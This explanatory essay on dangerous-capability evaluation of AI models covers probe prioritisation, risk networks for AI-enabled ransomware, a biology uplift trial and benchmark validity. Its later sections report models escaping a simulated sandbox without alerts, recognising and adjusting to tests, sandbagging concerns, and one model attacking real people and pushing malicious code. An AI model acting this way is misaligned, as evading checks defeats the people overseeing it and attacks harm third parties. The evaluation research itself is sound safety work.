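Six prompts may be enough to rank ten models on AIR-Bench, but running only those six doesn't show which of the other 5,688 would lead a particular model to do something harmful. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran all 5,694 prompts on two small open models, first five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both rounds (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554.

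To study how to choose prompts for the extra runs, they used only the five-run results to train a program that predicts, from a prompt's wording and meaning, how likely it is to produce an unsafe response. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe response in the first round, 16% produced one in the second. Among the tenth that the program ranked as riskiest, 41% did. An evaluator who could run the long test on only a tenth of these prompts would therefore find 2.54 times as many that produce unsafe responses by using the ranking as by choosing at random. For the other model, Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 1.87.

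The program was only slightly better than the simple rule of ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already produced unsafe responses, which gave 2.40 and 1.68. The counts may be too high, because the automatic grader agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 sampled responses, and one wrong mark in 150 runs is enough to add a prompt to the list. The approach also needs some unsafe responses to learn from, so it can't help with a capability for which no probe has yet produced one.

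Evaluators who choose probes this way can also no longer treat the pass rate as a simple estimate of how often the model succeeds. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that the pass rate on adaptively chosen questions may differ from the rate on the whole benchmark. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. An evaluator who also wants the model's overall success rate can set aside part of the budget for randomly chosen probes and estimate the rate from those alone.

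A test designed to measure average ability efficiently can delay the probes that would reveal a rare danger. A probe five points above the model's estimated ability provides less than a thirtieth as much information as one at the model's level, so an adaptive test would leave it until near the end. But suppose there is a 4% chance that the model has an isolated dangerous skill that its general ability doesn't predict, and the probe would reveal that skill 40% of the time. By the earlier calculation, that probe is worth about 1.5. The two measures differ because the ability scale assumes that a single number explains all of a model's results. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of safety, since a model can reliably refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document.

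### Testing ahead of the frontier

A probe that wouldn't change today's decision may still be useful if it shows how quickly models are approaching a threshold. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how well a battery of probes tracks danger as AI systems improve. They measure danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, and their estimate is the highest level that any probe has detected. They assume no false alarms, so this estimate is a lower bound on the true level.

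The battery has a sensitivity $r(u)$, the rate at which it detects danger around level $u$. If the true level is $y_t$, the chance that the battery has detected nothing above level $y$ is

$$F(y)=\exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t}r(u)\,du\right)$$

Each small step up the scale gives the battery another chance to detect the danger, and the probability of missing it every time is the product of the probabilities of missing it at each step. If sensitivity is a constant $k$, the estimate soon settles, on average, at about $1/k$ below the truth.

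Their main example sets the danger threshold at 5 and compares two batteries, whose results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. With the weaker battery, a model that reaches level 10 has an 8% chance of having crossed the threshold undetected. They then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build tests for more severe dangers, so that sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. For the weaker battery, the chance of missing the crossing altogether becomes

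$$e^{-(0.5\times1+0.1\times4)}=e^{-0.9}\approx0.4$$

For the stronger one it is only about 0.1, because that battery usually detects the crossing before the model reaches level 6.

The average delay before detection can hide this problem. If danger rises by one level per period, the weaker battery takes an average of 1.5 periods to detect a crossing when its sensitivity is constant, but 1.27 when its sensitivity falls. The average is lower because it includes only crossings that the battery eventually detects, and with falling sensitivity the battery misses many that it would otherwise have detected late.

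By the formula, an additional test that raises sensitivity from 0.1 to 0.5 over any one-level stretch above level 6 would cut the weaker battery's chance of a miss from 41% to 27%. The reduction is the same wherever that stretch lies, but testing between levels 6 and 7 gives an earlier warning than testing between levels 9 and 10.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's testing budget between dangers just beyond what current models can do and more severe ones, but they give no formula for the split. If evaluators test only for the nearer dangers, their estimates fall further and further behind when progress is faster than expected. If they test only around a distant threshold, they can't see models approaching it. They may then have little time to prepare, or may discover too late that they set the threshold too high.

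The numbers in the example are illustrative. The model assumes that danger has one dimension and that new tests are independent of old ones, so tests that share a blind spot would add less sensitivity than it predicts. The researchers considered fitting the model to published evaluations from Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI systems, but concluded that real sensitivities would be hard to work out from them.

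*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It simulates an evaluation every three months from 2025 to 2030 and assumes that the length of task models can complete doubles about every seven months. A task that would take a person twice as long costs twice as much to run. When the budget is too small, the simulated evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. The danger threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take a person about two weeks.

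With a tight budget, a score based on the difficulty-weighted share of tasks solved detected the crossing late and was increasingly likely to miss it entirely. Fitting a logistic curve to the results, much as item response theory does, avoided the delay even under large budget cuts. Results on the easier tasks were enough to locate the curve, so losing the hardest tasks did little harm.

The simulation favours the logistic method because the simulated models' results followed the kind of curve the method assumes. A real model might acquire a dangerous skill that its performance on easier tasks doesn't predict, and an evaluator who had dropped the hardest tasks would miss it. The simulation also doesn't compare either method with a real threshold crossing, so it doesn't show how often actual batteries miss one.

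## How are probe results turned into an estimate of risk?

A developer could know exactly what a model can do and still not know how much harm people will do with it. Someone has to attempt the misuse, the attempt has to succeed in the real world, and the resulting loss may be small or enormous. For crimes that happen many times a year, the expected yearly loss is roughly a product:

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{attempts}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{loss per success}$$

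A model's capability mainly affects the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds, though a more capable model may also tempt more people to try or let them do more damage.

Suppose the three factors are independent and each is uncertain threefold, meaning that an analyst is 95% sure the true value lies between a third of the best estimate and three times it. If the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty $F$ of the product is given by

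$$\ln F=\sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2+(\ln f_2)^2+(\ln f_3)^2}$$

where $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the uncertainties of the factors. With all three at 3, $F$ is about 6.7. Now suppose that further probes remove all doubt about capability and that this settles the chance of success completely, which is generous to the probes. Two uncertain factors remain, and $F$ falls only to 4.7. If the best estimate is \$100 million, the range narrows from \$15–670 million to \$21–470 million.

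Probes help even less when another factor is more uncertain. If the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of 10, knowing the model's capability exactly would reduce the total uncertainty in the risk estimate from 16-fold to 13-fold, while knowing the number of attempts exactly would reduce it to 4.7-fold.

### A network for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly losses from nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Each scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a method. The paper first uses crime statistics and expert review to set a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI.

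In the worked example, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt data, and demand a ransom. The best estimates are 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and a loss of about \$0.8 million per success. Multiplying these gives an estimated loss of \$102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at nine steps, including getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and gaining higher access rights (70%).

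Even without AI, the estimated number of groups ranges from 1 to 40. To get the best estimate of 10, the researchers started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware suppliers. They multiplied this by rough estimates of the shares that work in teams of ten, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. Testing a model can't make any of those shares more certain.

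To add AI, they turned each scenario into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities (nodes) with arrows from each node to the ones it directly influences. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a set of probabilities for its own values, given each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities across the nodes gives the probability of any complete set of values.

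The starting nodes here are results on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The value of each node is the hardest task that the model can solve. Arrows run from these nodes to the steps of the attack, the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage. Because every step is necessary, the chance of a successful attack at benchmark level $B$ is

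$$P(\text{success}\mid B)=\prod_i P(\text{step }i\mid\text{step }i-1,\,B)$$

For example, BountyBench scores inform the estimated chance of breaking into a company's network, and Cybench scores inform the chance of moving through it. Some of these links are weak. The risk model makes the size of the ransom depend on Cybench scores, although the researchers doubt that the two are closely related.

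No data show how solving a benchmark task changes an attacker's chances, so experts estimate the conditional probabilities. Murray and colleagues asked 43 security specialists to take part, and nine agreed. Each considered a hypothetical model that could solve a given task and all easier ones. For every factor, the expert gave a best estimate, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave 50 sets of answers, then revised them after a group discussion.

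The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers and ran a simulation. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. Using one expert per run preserved the link between an expert's answers, since someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more damage.

This process takes weeks or months, so the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different specialists. The model also produced a second set of estimates for the ransomware scenario.

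### What the network estimates

The table gives the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario, with 5–95% ranges in brackets. "Current" means the best models of October 2025, and "saturated" means a model that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

| Quantity | Current | Saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
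| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Total loss per year | \$103m (\$9m–\$1.7bn) | \$196m (\$30m–\$2.9bn) |

The table's \$103 million isn't comparable to the baseline of \$102 million. The baseline is a product of best estimates, while the table gives the peak of a simulated distribution, which lies far below the average when a few outcomes are very large. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, current AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios.

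The most likely loss almost doubles from current to saturated models, but the range for current models alone spans a factor of about 200. The doubling is more trustworthy than either total because a mistake in, for instance, the baseline number of groups would affect both totals in the same way. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider comparisons more useful. They also found that all four factors (groups, attempts, chance of success and damage) contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so measuring any one of them perfectly would still leave much of the uncertainty.

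The network also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions push the estimates up. On the other hand, the nine scenarios leave out kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet.

### How much depends on the experts

The human experts expected AI to increase losses from ransomware far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups gave similar probabilities, with an average gap of at most 6%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If three factors are each 54% lower, their product is about ten times lower.

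The human experts disagreed about what limits the number of ransomware groups. Some thought better AI would bring in new attackers. Others argued that the main barrier is getting accepted by an established ransomware supplier, rather than technical skill, and one supplier had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. If they are right, even a large increase in hacking ability would add few groups. Hacking probes provide no evidence about which side is right, because they measure only technical ability.

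The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave an estimate a third as high as the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Averaging over more experts would reduce the effect of mistakes like this, but it wouldn't correct an error that most of them share.

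In the simulated experts' estimates, current AI appeared to reduce the expected loss in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because their responses suggested that today's tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the apparent reduction comes from the shape of their uncertainty ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best estimate stays the same.

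### Turning many scores into one level

The network uses a single capability level from each benchmark, but models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues used a model that had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones. The ranking was also rough, since it came mostly from a language model's judgements, with a human expert checking part of it.

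Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a more direct method. The evaluator groups probes by difficulty, runs each several times and plots the success rate at each level. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls through a middle range and ends near zero. The evaluator chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that rate.

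Irregular acknowledges that this number loses information. Take two hypothetical models with these success rates:

| Difficulty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 35% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

At a success-rate cut-off of 10%, models A and B both have a capability level of 4. At 50%, model A's level is about 3.4 and model B's is 1.4. If an attack requires three independent steps of difficulty 3 and allows no retries, model A succeeds 51% of the time and model B 0.8%. An analyst who used the 10% cut-off would enter the same level for both models in a risk model and miss this 64-fold difference.

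The level can also seem more precise than it is. If a model succeeds on 2 of 20 probes at difficulty 4, the 95% interval for its success rate at that difficulty runs from about 1% to 32%, so the true crossing point could easily be at a neighbouring level.

Irregular's approach links capability levels to risk through threat models, each of which may include several routes to the same harm. Each route sets minimum levels for several skills, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the minimums for at least one route. For example, if the threat is an AI that attacks large company networks entirely by itself, a model that can only write convincing phishing emails doesn't meet all the minimums for any route. It would be much more worrying if it also had even basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines. This method identifies which combinations of skills matter, but it doesn't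 estimate how many people will use them or how much damage will result.

### When a benchmark is full

In April 2026, six months after the date of the "current" estimates, Claude Mythos Preview solved Cybench completely. In the ransomware network, this moves every factor that depends on Cybench to its highest setting, where it will stay for all later models, even if they are far better at hacking.

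The saturated estimate is then best read as a minimum, assuming the experts were right about the rest and greater ability doesn't reduce risk. The experts considered a model that could solve the hardest task they were given, and they had no harder task on which to base a higher estimate. This minimum applies in full only to a model that has also saturated BountyBench.

A saturated benchmark is still useful. A small model that fails half of Cybench is clearly below the level that the experts associated with the largest losses. If a new model from a leading developer scored only 70%, the evaluator could reasonably suspect that the set-up was faulty or that the model was deliberately underperforming.

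Estimating the risk from the strongest models requires harder tasks. Irregular's own challenges might work, since GPT-6 Astra failed most of them. But the experts would have to estimate every factor again for the new difficulty levels, which could take months, and models might soon saturate the new benchmark. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench partly because models had not yet saturated it.

### From an estimate to a threshold

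Developers also need a threshold for when to act on an estimate of yearly losses. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to define one. They object that companies' current thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs and depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Many of these thresholds also compare a new model with earlier AI systems instead of with what people can do without AI. Each small increase in risk could then look acceptable while the total becomes intolerable.

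In one proposal, analysts break a threshold into variables they can measure, such as the quality of AI-written phishing messages, and connect them in a network. The final node might have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". A developer could then commit, for example, to adding safeguards whenever the probability of "intolerable" exceeded 5%.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing and don't propose a definitive threshold. They also want a network that can work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. Murray and colleagues' network is too simple for that because it contains only each step's probability given the previous step and the benchmark score. Those probabilities are enough to calculate the chance of a whole attack, but not the chance that one step succeeded given that a later one did.

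Jackson and colleagues also want the network to learn from new evidence. One way is to turn an expert's opinion into a beta prior and update it with real results. Suppose an expert thinks a step succeeds 60% of the time, and the analyst counts this opinion as ten observations, six successes and four failures. If two of ten real attempts then succeed, the estimate becomes 8 out of 20, or 40%. If the opinion counted as 100 observations, the same ten attempts would lower the estimate only to 56%. When real data are scarce, the result depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives the experts.

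Checking such a network is difficult because there is no record of intolerable AI-enabled attacks to compare it with. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial tests, such as whether its results agree with those of red teaming and whether it can predict recent incidents from earlier data. They add that even with precise probabilities, society would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable. People who bear the risk may set that limit differently from the companies that create it.

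### A laboratory trial

Researchers can sometimes measure directly whether a model's help improves real outcomes. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

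The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They had training in safety and in using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6.

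Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the group with models than in the other group. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

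*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that a study of harmful uses should not treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. It recommends choosing the smallest worrying effect in advance, such as a fivefold increase in what people can do, and testing whether the data rule it out. The trial's interval excludes a fivefold increase for these models, novices and tasks, but not a doubling.

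Likelihood ratios show the same contrast. If we give each hypothesis the baseline success rate that best fits the results, the results on the main measure are about 39 times as probable under no effect as under a fivefold increase, but only 2.6 times as probable as under a doubling. Someone who started with even odds between no effect and a doubling would still give the doubling a 28% probability.

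The trial had little power because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate observed in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require roughly 250 people in each group.

The trial also provided an unusual check on expert forecasts. Before the results were known, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how many would succeed unaided and how much the models would help. The cyber experts' estimates have had no comparable test, though one trial in biology doesn't show that those experts made the same mistake.

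The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In the DNA task, the 2025 models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A newer model that made fewer such errors could remove an obstacle that stopped many people. Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, matched the best human specialist on Anthropic's RNA task, though that test was done on a computer. Users may also have become better at getting help from models. In the trial, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph for advice. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

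Some obstacles may remain even as models improve. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see hands-on techniques demonstrated. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

Repeating an eight-week trial for every new model would be slow. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to fit a formula that uses a new model's benchmark scores to predict how much it would help people. New trials would then be run only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a limit. Fitting the formula would take many trials, and it would work only if benchmark scores track what people achieve with the models. The models in the eight-week trial had been chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, yet they made no clear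 difference to how many novices finished the core tasks.

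## When do probes stop being interchangeable?

Treating tested and untested probes as exchangeable means making the same forecast no matter which of them were tested. That is hard to defend when the evaluator chose the tested probes for a reason. Fifty-nine clean probes put the upper bound on the success rate at 5%, but only for probes like those 59.

Evaluators pick probes that they can build and grade. A probe has to be legal and safe to run, finish in the time available, and have an outcome that a program or an expert can grade. Few real attacks meet all these conditions.

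This selection can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. The simulated networks that Claude Mythos Preview attacked had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI warned that the model might not be able to attack well-defended systems. The opposite error occurred with Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores on biology tasks barely rose even though it helped experts much more than earlier models had.

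Suppose 70% of dangerous uses resemble probes that someone can build, and the model fails all 59 such probes it is given. The upper bound on its success rate is 5% for that 70% of uses, but the results put no limit on the other 30%. The bound for dangerous uses as a whole is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100%, or 33.5%, and more probes of the same kind cannot bring it below 30%. To get below 30%, the evaluator has to assume something about how the two kinds of use are related.

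Kaur tried to measure how much two popular test suites differ from real use. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of 400 harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network's representation of its meaning. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

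This is weaker evidence than it looks, because requests for help with crimes will resemble each other more than they resemble a mixture of homework and recipes, even if they are a perfect sample of what criminals ask. Kaur acknowledges that the real queries cover only ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks. Finding out would take a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. A developer could privately compare the benchmarks with misuse attempts on its own service, but only with those it had noticed.

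### Old probes and fresh ones

A battery can also stop being representative as it ages, because developers may train on published probes, deliberately or by accident. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared 24 models' results on a fixed leaderboard with their results on newly generated tests of the same four subjects. For the safety tests, a language model wrote harmful requests based on records of real incidents, and another judged whether each answer was safe.

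Some models did far worse on the fresh safety tests. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8% safe to 51.7%, and Gemini 3 from 93.1% to 55.5%. But Claude 3.5 stayed at 99.3%, and Qwen3.5 27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%. With about 1,800 fresh prompts, sampling error accounts for only a few points of these changes.

The two sets of tests also ranked the models in unrelated orders. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.36. Deniz and colleagues traced much of this disagreement to the leaderboard, which averaged seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its text contains harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.67, so most of the disagreement came from mixing unlike tests rather than from the age of the prompts.

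They report a similar pattern on another leaderboard, HELM Safety, but the figures there don't support the explanation well. Among ten models, the correlation with the fresh tests was 0.60 for the full HELM average and slightly lower, 0.51, for the refusal-only average.

The fresh prompts weren't a random sample either, because Deniz and colleagues favoured ones that were hard, separated other models well and differed from the old ones. Any of these choices could have lowered the scores, as could the models' familiarity with the old prompts. Batteries from three separate runs of the generator ranked the models in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.93. One fresh battery could therefore replace another for ranking models, but it couldn't replace the old leaderboard's average.

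Even within the fresh tests, the form of a request greatly affected the results. In the privacy tests, GPT-5 never revealed someone's personal data when the prompt was framed as a database query, but it did so on 93.4% of prompts that asked it to paraphrase a record. An evaluator who had run 59 database prompts and no others would have put the upper bound on the disclosure rate at 5%.

SSP-Bench measures how models behave rather than what they can do, and old probes mislead in a different direction for each. A model that has memorised the answers to a public hacking test will score too high, so memorisation can't explain a clean result. But a model that has learned to refuse a published list of requests may get a clean result on that list and still comply with new requests.

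### One cause that hides every success

Even a perfectly representative battery can mislead if something prevents the model from succeeding on any of it. The simplest cause is refusal. In one of AISI's tests, models could try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without triggering an alert 45% of the time, while no earlier model had reached 15%.

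If AISI had counted refusals as failures, the success rate would have been 16% (0.36 × 45%), and the model would have looked much like its predecessors. This version refused most of the time even though the developer had switched off its safeguards, so removing safeguards doesn't guarantee that a model will attempt a task.

A computing budget that is too small can have the same effect. In the RNA design task for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Human participants had two to three hours. Outside reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

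The model still passed Anthropic's first mark on that task, so the budget may have lowered its score but didn't hide its ability altogether. On harder tasks, a limited budget could hide the ability completely. AISI found that Mythos Preview's results on cyberattacks were still improving at 100 million tokens. If every task in a battery needs ten million tokens and the evaluator allows one million, the evaluation will find no dangerous capability, no matter how many tasks there are.

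### Models that recognise a test

A model might also hold back because it recognises a test. According to 凤凰网科技's report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. That figure doesn't show how often the model acted on the possibility. Anthropic tried to measure this by looking at the model's internal activity in the transcripts of an automated audit of its behaviour. A judge then scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice.

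*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

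It isn't obvious whether a model's belief that it is in a simulation leads to more or fewer successes in a test of dangerous capabilities. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Such a belief could therefore make a model more willing to attack, which would increase successes. But the model also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

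Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. The behaviour alone fits both explanations.

All these findings come from tests of how models choose to behave, and none shows a model deliberately failing a dangerous-capability probe. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). This is somewhat reassuring, but internal use is mostly ordinary work, where a model has less reason to hide an ability.

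### How a shared cause limits the evidence

A shared cause of failure limits how much clean results can lower the odds that a model has a capability, just as elicitation that never brings out the capability does. Suppose a capable model would normally succeed on 5% of probes, but there is a 10% chance that a shared cause prevents every success. By the earlier formula, the model then has a 14.4% chance of a clean result on 59 probes. That result divides the odds of the capability by about 7, instead of the 21 it would without the shared cause. However many probes come back clean, they can't divide the odds by more than 10 in total.

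If the model has the capability, there is now a 70% chance that the shared cause is hiding it (0.1 divided by 0.144). A long clean run from a capable model is therefore more likely to be due to a fault in the testing than to bad luck.

The evaluator could instead look for the cause directly, for example by raising the computing budget or checking whether the model tried. Suppose a check finds the cause 80% of the time when it is present and never gives a false positive. Suppose also that the cause is equally likely whether or not the model is capable. The table shows the results for an evaluator who started at 50% and has already run 59 clean probes.

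| What the evaluator does next | Total reduction in the odds | Probability of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7-fold | 12.6% |
| 59 more probes, all clean | 9.8-fold | 9.3% |
| Unlimited probes, all clean | 10-fold | 9.1% |
| The check, which finds nothing | 14-fold | 6.5% |
| The check, then 59 more clean probes | 42-fold | 2.3% |

The check has a 14% chance of finding the cause. If it does, the probability goes back to 50%, because a battery that couldn't produce a success carries no information. But the evaluator then knows what to fix and can run the battery again.

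In the earlier example with losses of 5 and 100, the developer skips safeguards only if the probability is below 5%. More probes alone have no value to that developer here, because even an endless clean run leaves the probability at 9.1%. The comparison between more probes and the check is closer if the developer starts at 10%. The first 59 clean probes then lower the probability to 1.6%, so the developer would release the model without safeguards, and more probes could prevent a mistake by finding a success. Another 59 probes reduce the expected loss by 0.43, and no number of them reduces it by more than 0.45. The check reduces it by 0.79, provided that a developer who finds the cause removes it and reruns the 59 probes.

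These limits apply only if the cause blocks every success. If it just cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5%, there is no 10-fold limit, and 147 clean probes give as much evidence as 59 would without the cause.

For the same reason, the figures on test recognition can't simply replace the 10% in the formula. Suppose a model has an independent chance of recognising the test in each run and holds back whenever it does. If it recognises the test in 43% of runs, a 5% success rate falls to 2.85%, and the evaluator needs 104 clean probes instead of 59 to reach the same 5% standard. At 96%, the success rate falls to 0.2% and the evaluator needs about 1,500. Both are demanding but possible. More probes stop helping only if the model recognises the whole battery, or holds back for a reason that applies to all of it.

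Kaur makes a more general version of this argument. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on the capability only through that policy, so all the results together can't provide more information about the capability than the policy itself would. A different kind of test doesn't help either if the model recognises it and follows the same policy.

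### When one battery can serve many groups

So far, the aim has been to estimate a single success rate, but different groups of people may use a model differently. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out when one set of probes is enough for every group. They call each group's mix of requests an environment, and the evaluator wants to estimate the model's average result in each of $m$ environments to within an error of $\varepsilon$.

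If the environments have no requests in common, results in one may provide no information about another. The evaluator then needs a number of probes proportional to $m/\varepsilon^2$, which is no better than testing each environment separately. Asking only for the result in the worst environment doesn't help, because any environment could be the worst.

When two groups make overlapping requests, an evaluator can use one battery of probes for both. Suppose 80% of one group's requests are about chemistry and 20% about coding, and the other group has the reverse mix. The evaluator can run a battery that is half chemistry and half coding, and weight the results differently for each group. For the first group, each chemistry result counts 1.6 times and each coding result 0.4 times. In general, a result on request $z$ gets the weight $p_i(z)/q(z)$ for group $i$, where $p_i$ is the group's distribution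 of requests and $q$ is the battery's.

Large weights make the estimate noisier. Wu and colleagues measure this with the chi-squared radius, which describes how well the best possible battery covers the environment that fits it worst:

$$V=\min_q\,\max_i\left(\sum_z\frac{p_i(z)^2}{q(z)}-1\right)$$

They prove that the number of probes needed for every estimate to be within $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, is at most proportional to

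$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

In the example, $V$ is 0.36, and it would stay at 0.36 with a hundred groups as long as each had between 20% and 80% chemistry. With $\delta$ at 5%, going from two groups to a hundred only doubles the number of probes in the formula. If the groups had nothing in common, the number would rise at least 50-fold.

A badly matched battery loses this advantage. If half of a group's requests are about industrial control systems and only one probe in a thousand is, each of those results gets a weight of 500, and the evaluator may need about 250 times as many probes as they would by sampling that group's requests directly. Wu and colleagues also assume that the evaluator knows every environment's distribution, which may be realistic for a company's customers but not for future attackers.

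### Harm may need only one route

An attacker needs only one method that works, so the model's worst case matters here rather than its average. Suppose there are 20 ways to cause the same harm, and the model can carry out exactly one of them. An evaluator who tests 10 of the 20, chosen at random, will miss the working method half the time, however often they repeat each test. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests, which show only inputs and outputs, can't in general certify the worst case.

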